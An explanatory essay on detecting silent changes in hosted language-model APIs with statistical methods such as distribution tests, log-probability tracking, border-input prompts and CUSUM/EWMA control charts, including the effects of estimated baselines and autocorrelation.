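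The noise in a refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines, follows the same formula. The rate responds directly to changes in safety training or filters, which a mathematics benchmark might miss. But refusals of ordinary requests are rare, and counts of rare events are not normally distributed. If a model refuses 2% of 100 requests a day, the standard deviation is 1.4 points and the upper three-sigma limit is 6.2%. Seven or more refusals, enough to exceed the limit, occur by chance on 0.41% of days, three times as often as the normal distribution predicts. Adding borderline requests, which the model refuses about half the time, makes the distribution more symmetric and the score more sensitive.

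### Length and other features of the text

Pass rates reduce each answer to right or wrong, which discards most of the information in the text. Answer length can be computed for any prompt without a marking scheme. A chart of answer length would probably have shown a shift when Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to write shorter answers.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, compared models on word count, sentiment, vocabulary and other features of their text. They had five OpenAI models, all now old, write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets each. For each feature they applied the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

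$$D = \sup_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

Here $F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in the first batch with a feature value of at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the corresponding share for the second batch. If 40% of the old answers and 55% of the new ones have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.15. The test can detect a change in the spread or shape of the distribution even when the average stays the same.

Dima and colleagues then mixed the output of two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to imitate a switch partway through data collection. Word count, the best single feature, distinguished 97% of pairs of 11,000-text batches whose mixtures differed by 3 percentage points, but none that differed by 2. Combining all the features, with a Bonferroni correction (a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests), detected a difference of 4 points but not 3.

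No feature detected a change of 1 percentage point, even with 22,000 texts. When two mixtures differ by a share of 1%, the true value of $D$ cannot exceed 0.01, but the test rejects at the 5% level only when the measured value reaches about 0.013. Oddly, the test never rejected at this size of change, although even two fresh samples from the same mixture should produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The paired batches may have shared most of their texts. If so, a live monitor, which has to collect new text every time, would do somewhat worse than these results suggest.

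The same paper includes a small change to a system prompt. Dima and colleagues told Llama 3 70B that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", along with an instruction to ignore this. The reviews looked normal, but their average sentiment score fell from 0.584 to 0.420. With a standard deviation of 0.532, that is 0.31 standard deviations for a single review. For a daily average of 100 independent reviews it would be 3.1, enough for a Shewhart chart to detect within days. (Telling the model that it was the brightest and happiest also lowered the score, to 0.480.)

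### Distances between batches of answers

A chart of a single feature detects only changes that affect that feature. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method that compares whole answers instead. A customer collects one batch of answers from a reference and another from the API, then tests whether both come from the same distribution. The reference can be a local copy of an open-weight model, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

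The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function called a kernel, $k$, measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. For answers $y, y'$ from the reference and $w, w'$ from the API, the discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(y,w)].$$

If answers resemble others from their own batch more than answers from the other batch, the MMD is positive. If the two distributions are the same, it is zero. Gao and colleagues use a kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

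$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

Suppose each answer is one word, "yes" or "no", and the reference gives "yes" 80% of the time and the API 60%. Two reference answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two API answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The MMD is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2(0.56) = 0.08$. This equals $2 \times (0.8 - 0.6)^2$, so the MMD grows with the square of the difference between the two "yes" rates.

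For longer answers, the Hamming kernel's expected number of matches is the sum of the expected matches at each position. The test therefore compares the mix of tokens at each position but ignores how tokens at different positions depend on each other, so two different distributions can have an MMD of zero. Other kernels avoid this but need more data. One counts only exact matches between whole answers, which hardly ever occur in a small batch of long answers. A kernel can also compare answers by whether they are correct, but the test then detects only differences in accuracy.

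The customer can run a permutation test to check whether an observed MMD could be due to chance. The test pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. At the 5% level, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. It did much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024 as different from Meta's released weights.

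Other distances can replace the token matches. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) turns texts into embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, then groups these into clusters and compares how many fall in each. It reports little benefit from using more than about ten clusters. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also uses embeddings, but compares them by energy distance, which is closely related to the MMD. One measurement takes 800 requests of a few tokens each. A rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025) needs the token probabilities of a locally run reference model, which rules out closed models.

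Short answers from a fixed list make the comparison cheaper. The audit in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to choose a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often, even when asked to choose at random. It sends five such questions to an endpoint 50 times each, compares the counts with a stored reference using a chi-squared test, and combines the five p-values. For four current models, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But the endpoint in these trials served either the claimed model or one of 15 others, and a completely different model is much easier to detect than a lightly modified one.

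### Token probabilities

Random sampling adds noise to every method so far. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model draws its next token. Reading the log probabilities directly removes the sampling noise. They still fluctuate slightly between identical requests, because the calculation depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

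Chauvin and colleagues built log probability tracking on this. It compares two batches of requests as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" $N$ times for each batch, asking for a single token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. APIs that offer these return between 5 and 20.
2. List every token that appears in either batch. If a token is missing from a reply, give it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value cannot be higher.
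3. Average each token's log probability within each batch, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $m$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

5. Run a permutation test on $S$, as for the MMD, to get a p-value.

A prompt of one meaningless letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which affects its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about 1%.

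To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark of small modifications to models. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in total, by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, removing weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They tested each method by comparing ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from a variant, and also by comparing the original with itself.

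The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that a comparison with a changed model scores higher than a comparison with an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The benchmark method uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Input and output tokens per test | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
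| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, since the accuracy intervals for the first two overlap. The algebra method is also more sensitive than an ordinary pass rate because it averages the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains on some questions don't cancel losses on others.

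The yearly costs are for one request per prompt per hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a fresh batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting a full batch every hour would cost ten times as much, or about $1.40 a year for log probability tracking and $3,300 for the algebra questions.

Log probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. For one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. TinyChange doesn't include hidden system prompts, routing changes or faulty servers, so its results don't cover several of the changes that providers have made.

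The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts balanced between two answers

In a later paper, Chauvin and colleagues achieved similar sensitivity using only the output text. They looked for border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, and sent them at the lowest available temperature.

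The effect is easy to calculate for two tokens. Let $g$ be the gap between their logits and $T$ the temperature, so that the likelier token has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. If a small change in the model alters the gap by $\Delta g$, the probability moves by about $p(1-p)\Delta g/T$. A single answer, counted as 1 or 0, has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The shift per answer, in standard deviations, is therefore

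$$\delta \approx \frac{\Delta g}{T}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Lowering $T$ increases $\delta$ without limit when the tokens are tied, because $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter. Otherwise, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ falls, and $\delta$ goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version for any number of tokens. The table gives exact values for a change that widens the gap by 0.05.

| Gap before the change | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ |
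|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 0.025 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.003 | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the tied prompt is barely better than the other. At 0.01, the model's answers to it change from an even split to one answer 99% of the time. The same formula explains why questions that a model always answers correctly add little to a benchmark score.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and small fluctuations in the calculation make near-ties behave like exact ones. To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints.

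The simplest test then compares the sets of answers, and reports a change if any token appears in one batch but not in the other. If the model really alternates between $k$ equally likely tokens, and the batches have $n_1$ and $n_2$ answers, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}.$$

If a change makes the model output only one of the $k$ tokens, the chance of missing it is at most $k^{-n_1}$. With two tokens and 50 reference answers, a miss is practically impossible. False alarms are a bigger problem. Even if nothing has changed, a new batch of three answers consists of a single repeated token 25% of the time. With ten new answers, this falls to 0.2%.

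In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts with three new answers each, and replaced the yes-or-no rule with a graded score. For each prompt they computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies, and averaged it over prompts. On an extended TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. At that price, the best competing method that used only output text reached 0.61. Model equality testing at zero temperature reached 0.88 at $67 a year. The $2.20 pays for a complete new batch every hour, so the comparable figure for log probability tracking is about $1.40, not $0.14.

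Border inputs are specific to one model. Leshin and colleagues point out that the old ones may no longer be balanced after a real change. The analyst may then have to search for new ones before monitoring can resume.

### From two batches to a score stream

Each distance above compares two batches. Repeating such a test every day would cause as many false alarms as any other daily significance test, but a chart can use the distance itself instead of the test's result.

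One way is to keep a reference batch from the baseline period and compute the distance $D_t$ between it and each day's new batch. Chance differences keep measures such as $S$ above zero even when the model is unchanged. The analyst therefore uses further batches from the baseline period to estimate the distance's normal mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and plots

$$z_t = \frac{D_t - m_0}{s_0}.$$

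These values can go into an EWMA or an upper CUSUM. A lower CUSUM is usually unnecessary, because a change in the model should make the distance grow. Distances tend to have a long upper tail, so thresholds calculated for normally distributed data will produce too many false alarms.

Another way is to put the comparison inside Page's recursion. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, take two new observations $x, x'$ and two from the reference, $y, y'$, and add

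$$v = k(x,x') + k(y,y') - k(x,y') - k(x',y) - c$$

to the sum, which restarts at zero as usual. Before a change, $v$ averages $-c$. Afterwards it averages the MMD minus $c$, so the constant acts as the allowance, and the sum climbs steadily only if the MMD exceeds $c$. In one simulated example, the variance of the data quadrupled at observation 200. The ordinary CUSUM, which used both distributions, raised its alarm at observation 212, and the kernel version, which used only samples from the first, at 225. *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023) compares whole blocks of new data with a stored reference set in a similar way, and is designed for dependent observations.

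Charting a distance from the reference makes small shifts harder to detect. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and a change moves the daily share of "yes" by $s$ standard deviations. With a large reference batch, the squared difference from the reference moves by about $s^2/\sqrt{2}$ of its own standard deviations, so a shift of 2 becomes 2.8, but a shift of 0.5 becomes only 0.18. For the shift of 0.5, Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of 29 measurements when charting the share itself and 115 when charting the squared difference, with each chart tuned to its own shift and an ARL0 of about 740. Absolute differences have much the same weakness.

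Averaging distances over many prompts recovers some of the loss. But when the analyst knows which direction matters, such as longer answers or lower accuracy, a signed score is better for catching slow drift. Log probabilities can also provide a signed score, because an analyst can run a two-sided CUSUM on the average log probability of a single token.

Monitors of hosted models have mostly used alarm rules other than CUSUM and EWMA charts. When Chauvin and colleagues tracked live endpoints, they compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the previous 24. They reported a change if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is closer to a Shewhart chart than to a CUSUM, and they mention CUSUM charts as a possible improvement. Leshin and colleagues instead accumulate evidence by combining p-values in a sequential test.

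### Sensitivity against relevance

The main objection to the most sensitive measures is that they also react to changes that make no difference to users. A new software library or GPU can slightly alter token probabilities without making the answers worse. Log probability tracking cannot distinguish such a change from a new model.

Experiments support the objection. When Leshin and colleagues replaced the software that ran a model but left the model unchanged, their monitor raised an alarm on the next measurement, as quickly as when they replaced the model with one from another family. The monitor took 18 measurements to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the provider Parasail confirmed that one of the monitor's live alarms coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that changes to an endpoint's configuration could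 make their test reject an unchanged model.

A larger distance doesn't reliably mean a larger loss of quality either. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of model versions on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and plotted the difference in accuracy against the MMD. The MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs were far apart even though both versions failed nearly every problem, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

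Infrastructure changes can still be harmful. A measure that tracked only the model's weights would have missed all three serving faults that degraded Claude in August 2025. Chauvin and colleagues also argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in outputs, because it can affect the reproducibility of research. That is a good reason for a researcher to want an alarm for such changes, though the alarm is less useful to a company that only needs its customer-service bot to keep working.

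Pass rates, by contrast, measure something users care about if the questions resemble the users' own tasks, but they are noisy and expensive. The DailyBench project ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap measure as a trigger for more thorough tests, which would save money. At GPT-4.1 prices, 1,600 short multiple-choice questions, enough for a one-point fall in the score to equal one standard deviation, cost about $0.60. Running them daily would cost over $200 a year, compared with $6 for running them after each of ten alarms. The saving is larger for long tasks such as programming, which cost far more per question.

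However, the trigger can miss changes that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop early, and a monitor that checks only that token would never start the benchmark. Running the benchmark on a slower schedule as well, perhaps weekly, would cover some of these cases.

Unusual prompts are also easy for a provider to recognize. A provider that wanted to avoid detection could send every request containing only the letter "x" to the old model. Providers could also block such requests, even unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests. Prompts taken from a customer's real workload are harder to recognize and test the behaviour that the customer depends on. However, their longer and more varied answers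 make each score noisier and more expensive.

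## What goes wrong when normal behaviour has to be estimated?

Textbook run lengths assume that the analyst knows the score's in-control mean and standard deviation. A customer of a hosted model has only the baseline period, and must use that sample's mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ instead:

$$\hat z_t = \frac{x_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Both estimates will be slightly wrong, and the same errors will affect every point on the chart as long as the customer keeps that baseline.

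### An error in the mean acts as a permanent shift

Suppose for now that the customer knows $\sigma$ and estimates only the mean. Then

$$\hat z_t = z_t + \frac{\mu - \hat\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The second term is constant, and with $n$ independent baseline measurements its typical size (one standard error) is $1/\sqrt n$. A CUSUM accumulates small constant deviations, so it responds to this term as it would to a real shift that began on the first day of monitoring.

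Siegmund's formula shows how much harm this does. Take the upper CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and let the estimated mean be one standard error too low. With 25 baseline points the apparent shift is 0.2, so $\Delta = 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ and

$$\text{ARL0} \approx \frac{e^{0.6 \times 6.166} - 0.6 \times 6.166 - 1}{2 \times 0.3^2} \approx 198.$$

If the mean is too high by the same amount, false alarms become rarer but the chart is slower to detect a real rise.

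| Baseline points | Error, in standard deviations | ARL0, mean too low | ARL0, mean too high | Delay for a one-sigma rise, mean too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 198 | 5,715 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 415 | 2,259 | 12.3 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 619 | 1,446 | 11.2 |
| Mean known exactly | 0 | 938 | 938 | 10.3 |

About one customer in six will estimate a mean that is at least one standard error too low. On a two-sided chart, an error in either direction increases false alarms, because it raises one sum's false alarm rate by more than it lowers the other's. With 100 baseline points, a mean that is off by one standard error in either direction cuts the two-sided ARL0 from 469 to 351.

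Lengthening the baseline helps only slowly. For 90% of customers to get an ARL0 of at least nine tenths of 938, the baseline would need about 10,700 points, or 29 years of daily scores. Collecting even 400 daily scores takes thirteen months, whereas the model behind the name deepseek-chat changed about every two months. Hourly scoring would supply 400 points in 17 days, but if scores from neighbouring hours resemble each other, those points contain less information than 400 independent ones.

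A customer can also shorten the baseline period by sending more questions each day. On the 100-question monitor, 100 baseline days give a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and asking 400 questions a day for 25 days gives the same standard error. But the extra questions do not average out any real day-to-day variation in the model's accuracy.

Estimation error affects charts tuned to small shifts most. In Lucas and Saccucci's run lengths for EWMA charts with an ARL0 of 500, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation triggers an alarm after an average of 84 measurements when $\lambda = 0.05$, and after 374 on a Shewhart chart. With 16 baseline points, the standard error of the estimated mean is also a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is off by that much, the average times to a false alarm fall from 500 measurements to these same values.

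The same problem affects any attempt to detect a change as small as the 0.4-point drop assumed for the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. A CUSUM tuned to that drop takes about 234 days to detect it. If a 100-day baseline puts the mean 0.4 points too high, the chart will raise an alarm just as soon even when nothing has changed, so the fault can't be distinguished from an ordinary estimation error.

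### An error in the standard deviation

If the estimated standard deviation is $c$ times the true one, every plotted value is divided by $c$. This is equivalent to running the chart on correctly scaled values with an allowance of $ck$ and a threshold of $ch$. An estimate 10% too small therefore turns $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ into 0.45 and 4.5, and the ARL0 falls from 938 to about 390.

For normally distributed scores, the standard error of $\hat\sigma$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 14% of $\sigma$ with 25 points, 7% with 100 and 3.5% with 400. The next table gives the one-sided ARL0 when the estimates are one standard error too low, first separately and then together.

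| Baseline points | Mean too low | Standard deviation too small | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 198 | 273 | 82 |
| 100 | 415 | 497 | 240 |
| 400 | 619 | 679 | 458 |

Roughly one customer in 40 will have both errors at least this large. Overestimating the standard deviation has the opposite effect. If the estimate comes from 100 points and is one standard error too large, the ARL0 doubles to about 1,870, and the delay for a one-sigma shift rises from 10.3 to 11.7.

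For a pass rate, a customer could calculate the standard deviation from the binomial formula instead of estimating it, but the result may be too small because the formula leaves out any real day-to-day variation in the model's accuracy. If the scores are autocorrelated, the variance that matters for the chart is larger than their ordinary variance.

### The average customer and the unlucky one

Jones, Champ and Rigdon worked out the distribution of the EWMA chart's run length when the baseline is estimated, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (2001). They found that estimation can cause substantially more false alarms and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. In *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004), they showed how to approximate the corresponding distribution for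 the CUSUM chart.

The right baseline size depends on what the analyst wants to guarantee. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that Charles Quesenberry concluded in 1993 that a Shewhart chart of individual measurements needs about 300 baseline points to behave, on average, as if the parameters were known. *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) puts the requirement for a CUSUM at "many hundreds". Quesenberry's figure describes average performance across many users, each with a different baseline, so it does not limit how badly any one user's chart can perform.

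Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues later studied that variation in *Another Look at the EWMA Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, treating the ARL0 as a random quantity because it depends on which baseline the user happens to draw. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) found that baselines would have to be "impractically large" to give users similar ARL0s. A later study, summarized by Does and colleagues, looked at the low end of the ARL0 distribution instead of its spread and called for even more data.

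The average ARL0 can be misleading. In the example with 100 baseline points and a known standard deviation, the one-sided ARL0 averaged over all possible baselines is about 1,400, well above the nominal 938, because a few customers get very long run lengths. Half of all customers get less than 938, and one in six gets less than 415. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, point out that adjusting the threshold to bring this average back to the nominal value makes the problem worse, because more charts then have short run lengths.

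Lombard and Hawkins defend averaging the ARL0 over all baselines when the analyst collects a fresh baseline after every alarm. Good and bad baselines then alternate, and the mean run length over many restarts approaches that average. They make this argument for self-starting charts, which keep updating their estimates as data arrive. If the analyst instead restarts from the original baseline, the relevant figure is the ARL0 given that baseline. This is the case for a customer who investigates an alarm, finds nothing and resumes monitoring.

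When a company monitors many endpoints, the effects of lucky and unlucky baselines on the false alarm rate don't fully cancel out. Suppose it runs 100 such charts, each with its own 100-day baseline, and resumes monitoring with the same baseline after each false alarm. The nominal ARL0 of 938 implies one false alarm every nine days across all the charts. The actual rate is about one every seven days, because charts with unlucky baselines produce more extra false alarms than charts with lucky baselines avoid.

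### Raising the threshold to protect most users

Since no practical baseline removes the error, an alternative is to choose a threshold that allows for it. The statisticians W. Albers and W. C. M. Kallenberg proposed designing charts so that a chosen share of users, such as 90%, get at least the promised ARL0. Gandy and Kvaløy showed how to do this for many kinds of chart with the bootstrap, a method that estimates the effect of sampling error by resampling the data. The procedure is as follows:

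1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the $n$ baseline points, and calculate the threshold that would give the promised ARL0 if the baseline described normal behaviour exactly.
2. Draw a new sample of $n$ points from the baseline, with replacement, and estimate the mean and standard deviation again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
3. For each new sample, calculate the threshold its owner would choose by taking that sample at face value. Then calculate the threshold that owner would really need if future scores came from the original baseline.
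4. Take the ratio of the needed threshold to the chosen one in each case, and find the value that 90% of the ratios do not exceed.
5. Multiply the threshold from step 1 by that value.

The original baseline stands in for the true distribution, and each new sample for another customer's baseline. An analyst who is confident that the scores are normally distributed can instead draw the new samples from a fitted normal curve.

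Gandy and Kvaløy tested this in simulations with a target ARL0 of 100. Without the adjustment, about half of the charts reached 100, and with 50 baseline points more than a fifth had an ARL0 below 50. With the adjustment, close to 90% reached 100. The method's 90% bounds held 87% of the time when computed by resampling a 50-point baseline, and 90% of the time when computed from a normal curve fitted to it. With 500 points, both rates were within a percentage point of 90%.

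The fitted curve failed when the data came from a strongly skewed exponential distribution, while resampling still worked well, particularly with 500 points. This matters for refusal counts and distances between batches of answers, which tend to be skewed. However, a small baseline may contain no rare high scores, and resampling cannot create them.

This protection slows detection somewhat. If only the mean is unknown, an analyst can calculate the adjusted threshold from Siegmund's formula by requiring an ARL0 of 938 even when the estimate is 1.28 standard errors too low. Only one customer in ten has an estimate that errs further in this harmful direction. The last three columns below show how the adjusted chart performs when a customer's estimated mean is correct.

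| Baseline points | Threshold $h$ | ARL0 | Delay at 0.5 sigma | Delay at 1 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean known exactly | 5.00 | 938 | 38 | 10.3 |
| 400 | 5.60 | 1,710 | 46 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 6.34 | 3,630 | 56 | 13.0 |
| 25 | 8.61 | 35,100 | 96 | 17.5 |

Gandy and Kvaløy describe the extra delay as slight, and it is under three measurements for a shift of one standard deviation with 100 or more baseline points. It is much larger with 25 points or for a shift of half a standard deviation. The ARL0 column also shows that, to protect the unluckiest customers, the method gives typical ones far fewer false alarms than they asked for, which slows detection for them.

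Does and colleagues nevertheless strongly recommend designing charts this way. Because the bootstrap gives a slightly different threshold each time, they advise averaging many runs, perhaps 100. They also describe published tables of adjusted constants for normally distributed data. When Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts are all adjusted, the CUSUM is the fastest to detect lasting shifts of almost every size, with the EWMA just behind. Gandy and Kvaløy's R package *spcadjust* (2017) applies their method to all three charts.

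### A guarantee with a margin for error

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose guarantee allows for estimation error. It monitors a neural network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a phone's signal. The phone sends some signals that the receiver already knows. The monitor hides a few of these from the network and compares the network's predictions with what arrived. It averages the errors over short time windows and puts the averages into a CUSUM, whose baseline is the mean of an initial set of calibration windows.

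The method gives a lower bound on the ARL0. For independent, normally distributed scores on the standard scale, the bound reduces to

$$\text{ARL0} \ge e^{2(k-\varepsilon)h},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated mean that the guarantee has to cover. Darabi and colleagues set this margin at two estimated standard errors, which should cover the true error about 95% of the time. With 100 baseline points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. For $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the guaranteed ARL0 then falls from 148 to 20, and restoring it to 148 requires raising $h$ to 8.3. The bound is cautious, since the chart's actual ARL0 with a correct mean is 938.

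Darabi and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate in 135 simulated cases, using five random seeds for each of 27 combinations of noise level, number of hidden signals and target ARL0. With 100 calibration windows, the chart met its target in 113 cases. In the worst case, the actual ARL0 was a fifth of the target. Most failures came at the lowest noise level, where occasional large errors by the network gave the scores a long upper tail that the threshold was not set to handle.

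Darabi and colleagues then set the threshold from the observed tail of the calibration scores, using a bootstrap to allow for uncertainty, and 128 of the 135 cases met the target. The seven remaining failures all came from one run, in which the calibration windows had underestimated the mean by more than the margin and, at low noise, had also underestimated the tail. A 95% margin will sometimes fail, and the operator of a real system would have no way of knowing when it had. With 200 calibration windows, all 135 cases met the target, five of them narrowly. In the run where the delay was measured, the higher threshold made the median detection delay 1.22 times as long.

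After each alarm, the full system estimated a new mean from a baseline of only three windows and kept its old variance estimate, which caused extra alarms. A customer who restarts a chart on a few days of data after a model update should expect the same. The simulations were also favourable because nearly every window represented a new, independent phone, whereas results from hourly queries to one endpoint may not be independent.

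### Was the model stable during the baseline period?

All these remedies assume that the baseline, however short, comes from an unchanged model. Shewhart himself considered choosing that sample the most difficult part of the job, according to Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*. ("Phase I" is the quality-control term for the baseline period.)

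Suppose a fault lowers the daily score by one standard deviation for 30 days of a 100-day baseline, and the provider then fixes it. The estimated mean is 0.3 standard deviations too low, and the mixture of good and bad days makes the estimated standard deviation 10% too large. If the same fault returns later, the lower CUSUM takes about 25 days to detect it instead of 10. While the model works normally, the upper CUSUM is likely to signal a false improvement, after about 190 days on average.

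The first check is to plot the baseline scores in order and look for jumps, trends and isolated extremes. Analysts commonly apply three-sigma limits to these scores, but checking many scores makes a false signal more likely. Jones-Farmer and colleagues calculate that, even with known parameters, the chance of at least one false signal in a stable series is 7.8% for 30 points and 12.6% for 50. For 100 points the chance is 24%, and widening the limits to about 3.5 standard deviations reduces it to 5%. CUSUM and EWMA charts have no particular advantage here, because all the data are already available and detection speed doesn't matter.

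For a lasting change, a change-point test is more sensitive. It splits the $n$ baseline scores after each possible date $j$ and compares the averages on either side:

$$T = \max_{1 \le j < n}\; \frac{\left|\bar x_{1:j} - \bar x_{j+1:n}\right|}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{n-j}}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation within the two parts. If the scores are independent, a permutation test that shuffles their order shows how large $T$ can be by chance. The date that gives the maximum is the estimate of when the change happened. If there may have been several changes, the analyst can repeat the test within each part.

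The test will still miss small changes. In a stable series of 100 points, $T$ reaches about 3 by chance one time in twenty. A fall of one standard deviation halfway through the series gives a value of about 5 and is easy to detect, but a fall of half a standard deviation gives about 2.5, so the test will usually miss it. When it does, the baseline mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above the model's current level, and the lower CUSUM will take about 142 days on average to raise an alarm. The change is real, but it happened before monitoring began, so a customer checking recent release notes would find no explanation for it.

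When the test finds a change, the analyst should not pool the data from both sides. For a hosted model, the practical choice is to keep only the scores since the last change, although this shortens the baseline and requires a higher threshold. Jones-Farmer and colleagues warn against automatically deleting isolated outliers, since they may be part of the normal variation, and removing them would make the limits too narrow. A network failure is a good reason to drop that day's score, but poor performance by the model is not. If many points fall outside the limits, the cause may be autocorrelation or a wrong assumption about the distribution.

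The baseline should also last long enough to include the slower variation that will occur during monitoring. Four hundred hourly scores cover little more than two weeks, so they include only two or three weekends and cannot show a monthly pattern.

No test on the score stream can detect a fault that was present throughout the baseline period. A customer of an open-weight model can check for such a fault by comparing the endpoint's answers with those of a local copy, but a customer of a closed model has no such reference. A chart for a closed model can therefore show only that the endpoint has changed since the baseline. If monitoring began during a long-running fault, the customer would see the eventual repair as a departure from normal behaviour.

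## What happens when measurements are not independent?

The run lengths given so far apply to independent scores. Positive autocorrelation means that neighbouring scores tend to resemble each other, so one low score makes another more likely even when the model has not changed. A CUSUM adds up these low scores just as it would after a real drop in quality, so it raises more false alarms.

### Where the dependence comes from

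One source of dependence is the load on the provider's servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) explains how other people's requests can change the answer to yours. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic split up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

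Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he switched to programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

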